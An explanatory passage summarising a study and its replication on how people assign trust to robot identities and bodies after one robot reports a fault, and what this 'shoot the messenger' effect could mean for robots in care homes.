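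Participants watched a video of two flying robots, one purple and one yellow, on a maintenance task. The purple robot flew away, and the yellow one later reported an air leak. The purple robot's identity had found the leak in some versions and caused it in others. Either the yellow robot gave the report in its own voice, or the purple robot's identity gave it through the yellow body.

In both studies, when the purple robot had caused the leak, people lost more trust in its identity than in its body. The original robots were named Bumble and Honey, which might have made one sound less competent and the other warmer. The replication used Andrew and Tyler, or Sarah and Lauren, and the robots' apparent gender made no real difference. In the replication, people also lost trust in the yellow body after it reported harm the purple robot caused, whichever voice it used. Bejarano and Williams call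 this a tendency to "shoot the messenger".

The replication did not reproduce the 2021 study's finding that people thought it less reasonable to trust the yellow body at all once another identity had spoken through it. Instead, people lost trust in both the yellow body and its usual identity. In both studies, people watched a video, so residents who live with robots may react differently.

The tendency to distrust the messenger could do harm in a care home. If residents or staff lose confidence in whichever robot reports a problem, the manager may be tempted to make the robots report less. People who blame a robot's identity can also miss the real cause. If a robot called Andrew ignores a fall because its microphone is broken, the home should repair that body, and renaming it won't help. If the cause is a bad rule on the server, every robot in the building has the same fault, including Tyler,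 whom the residents still trust.
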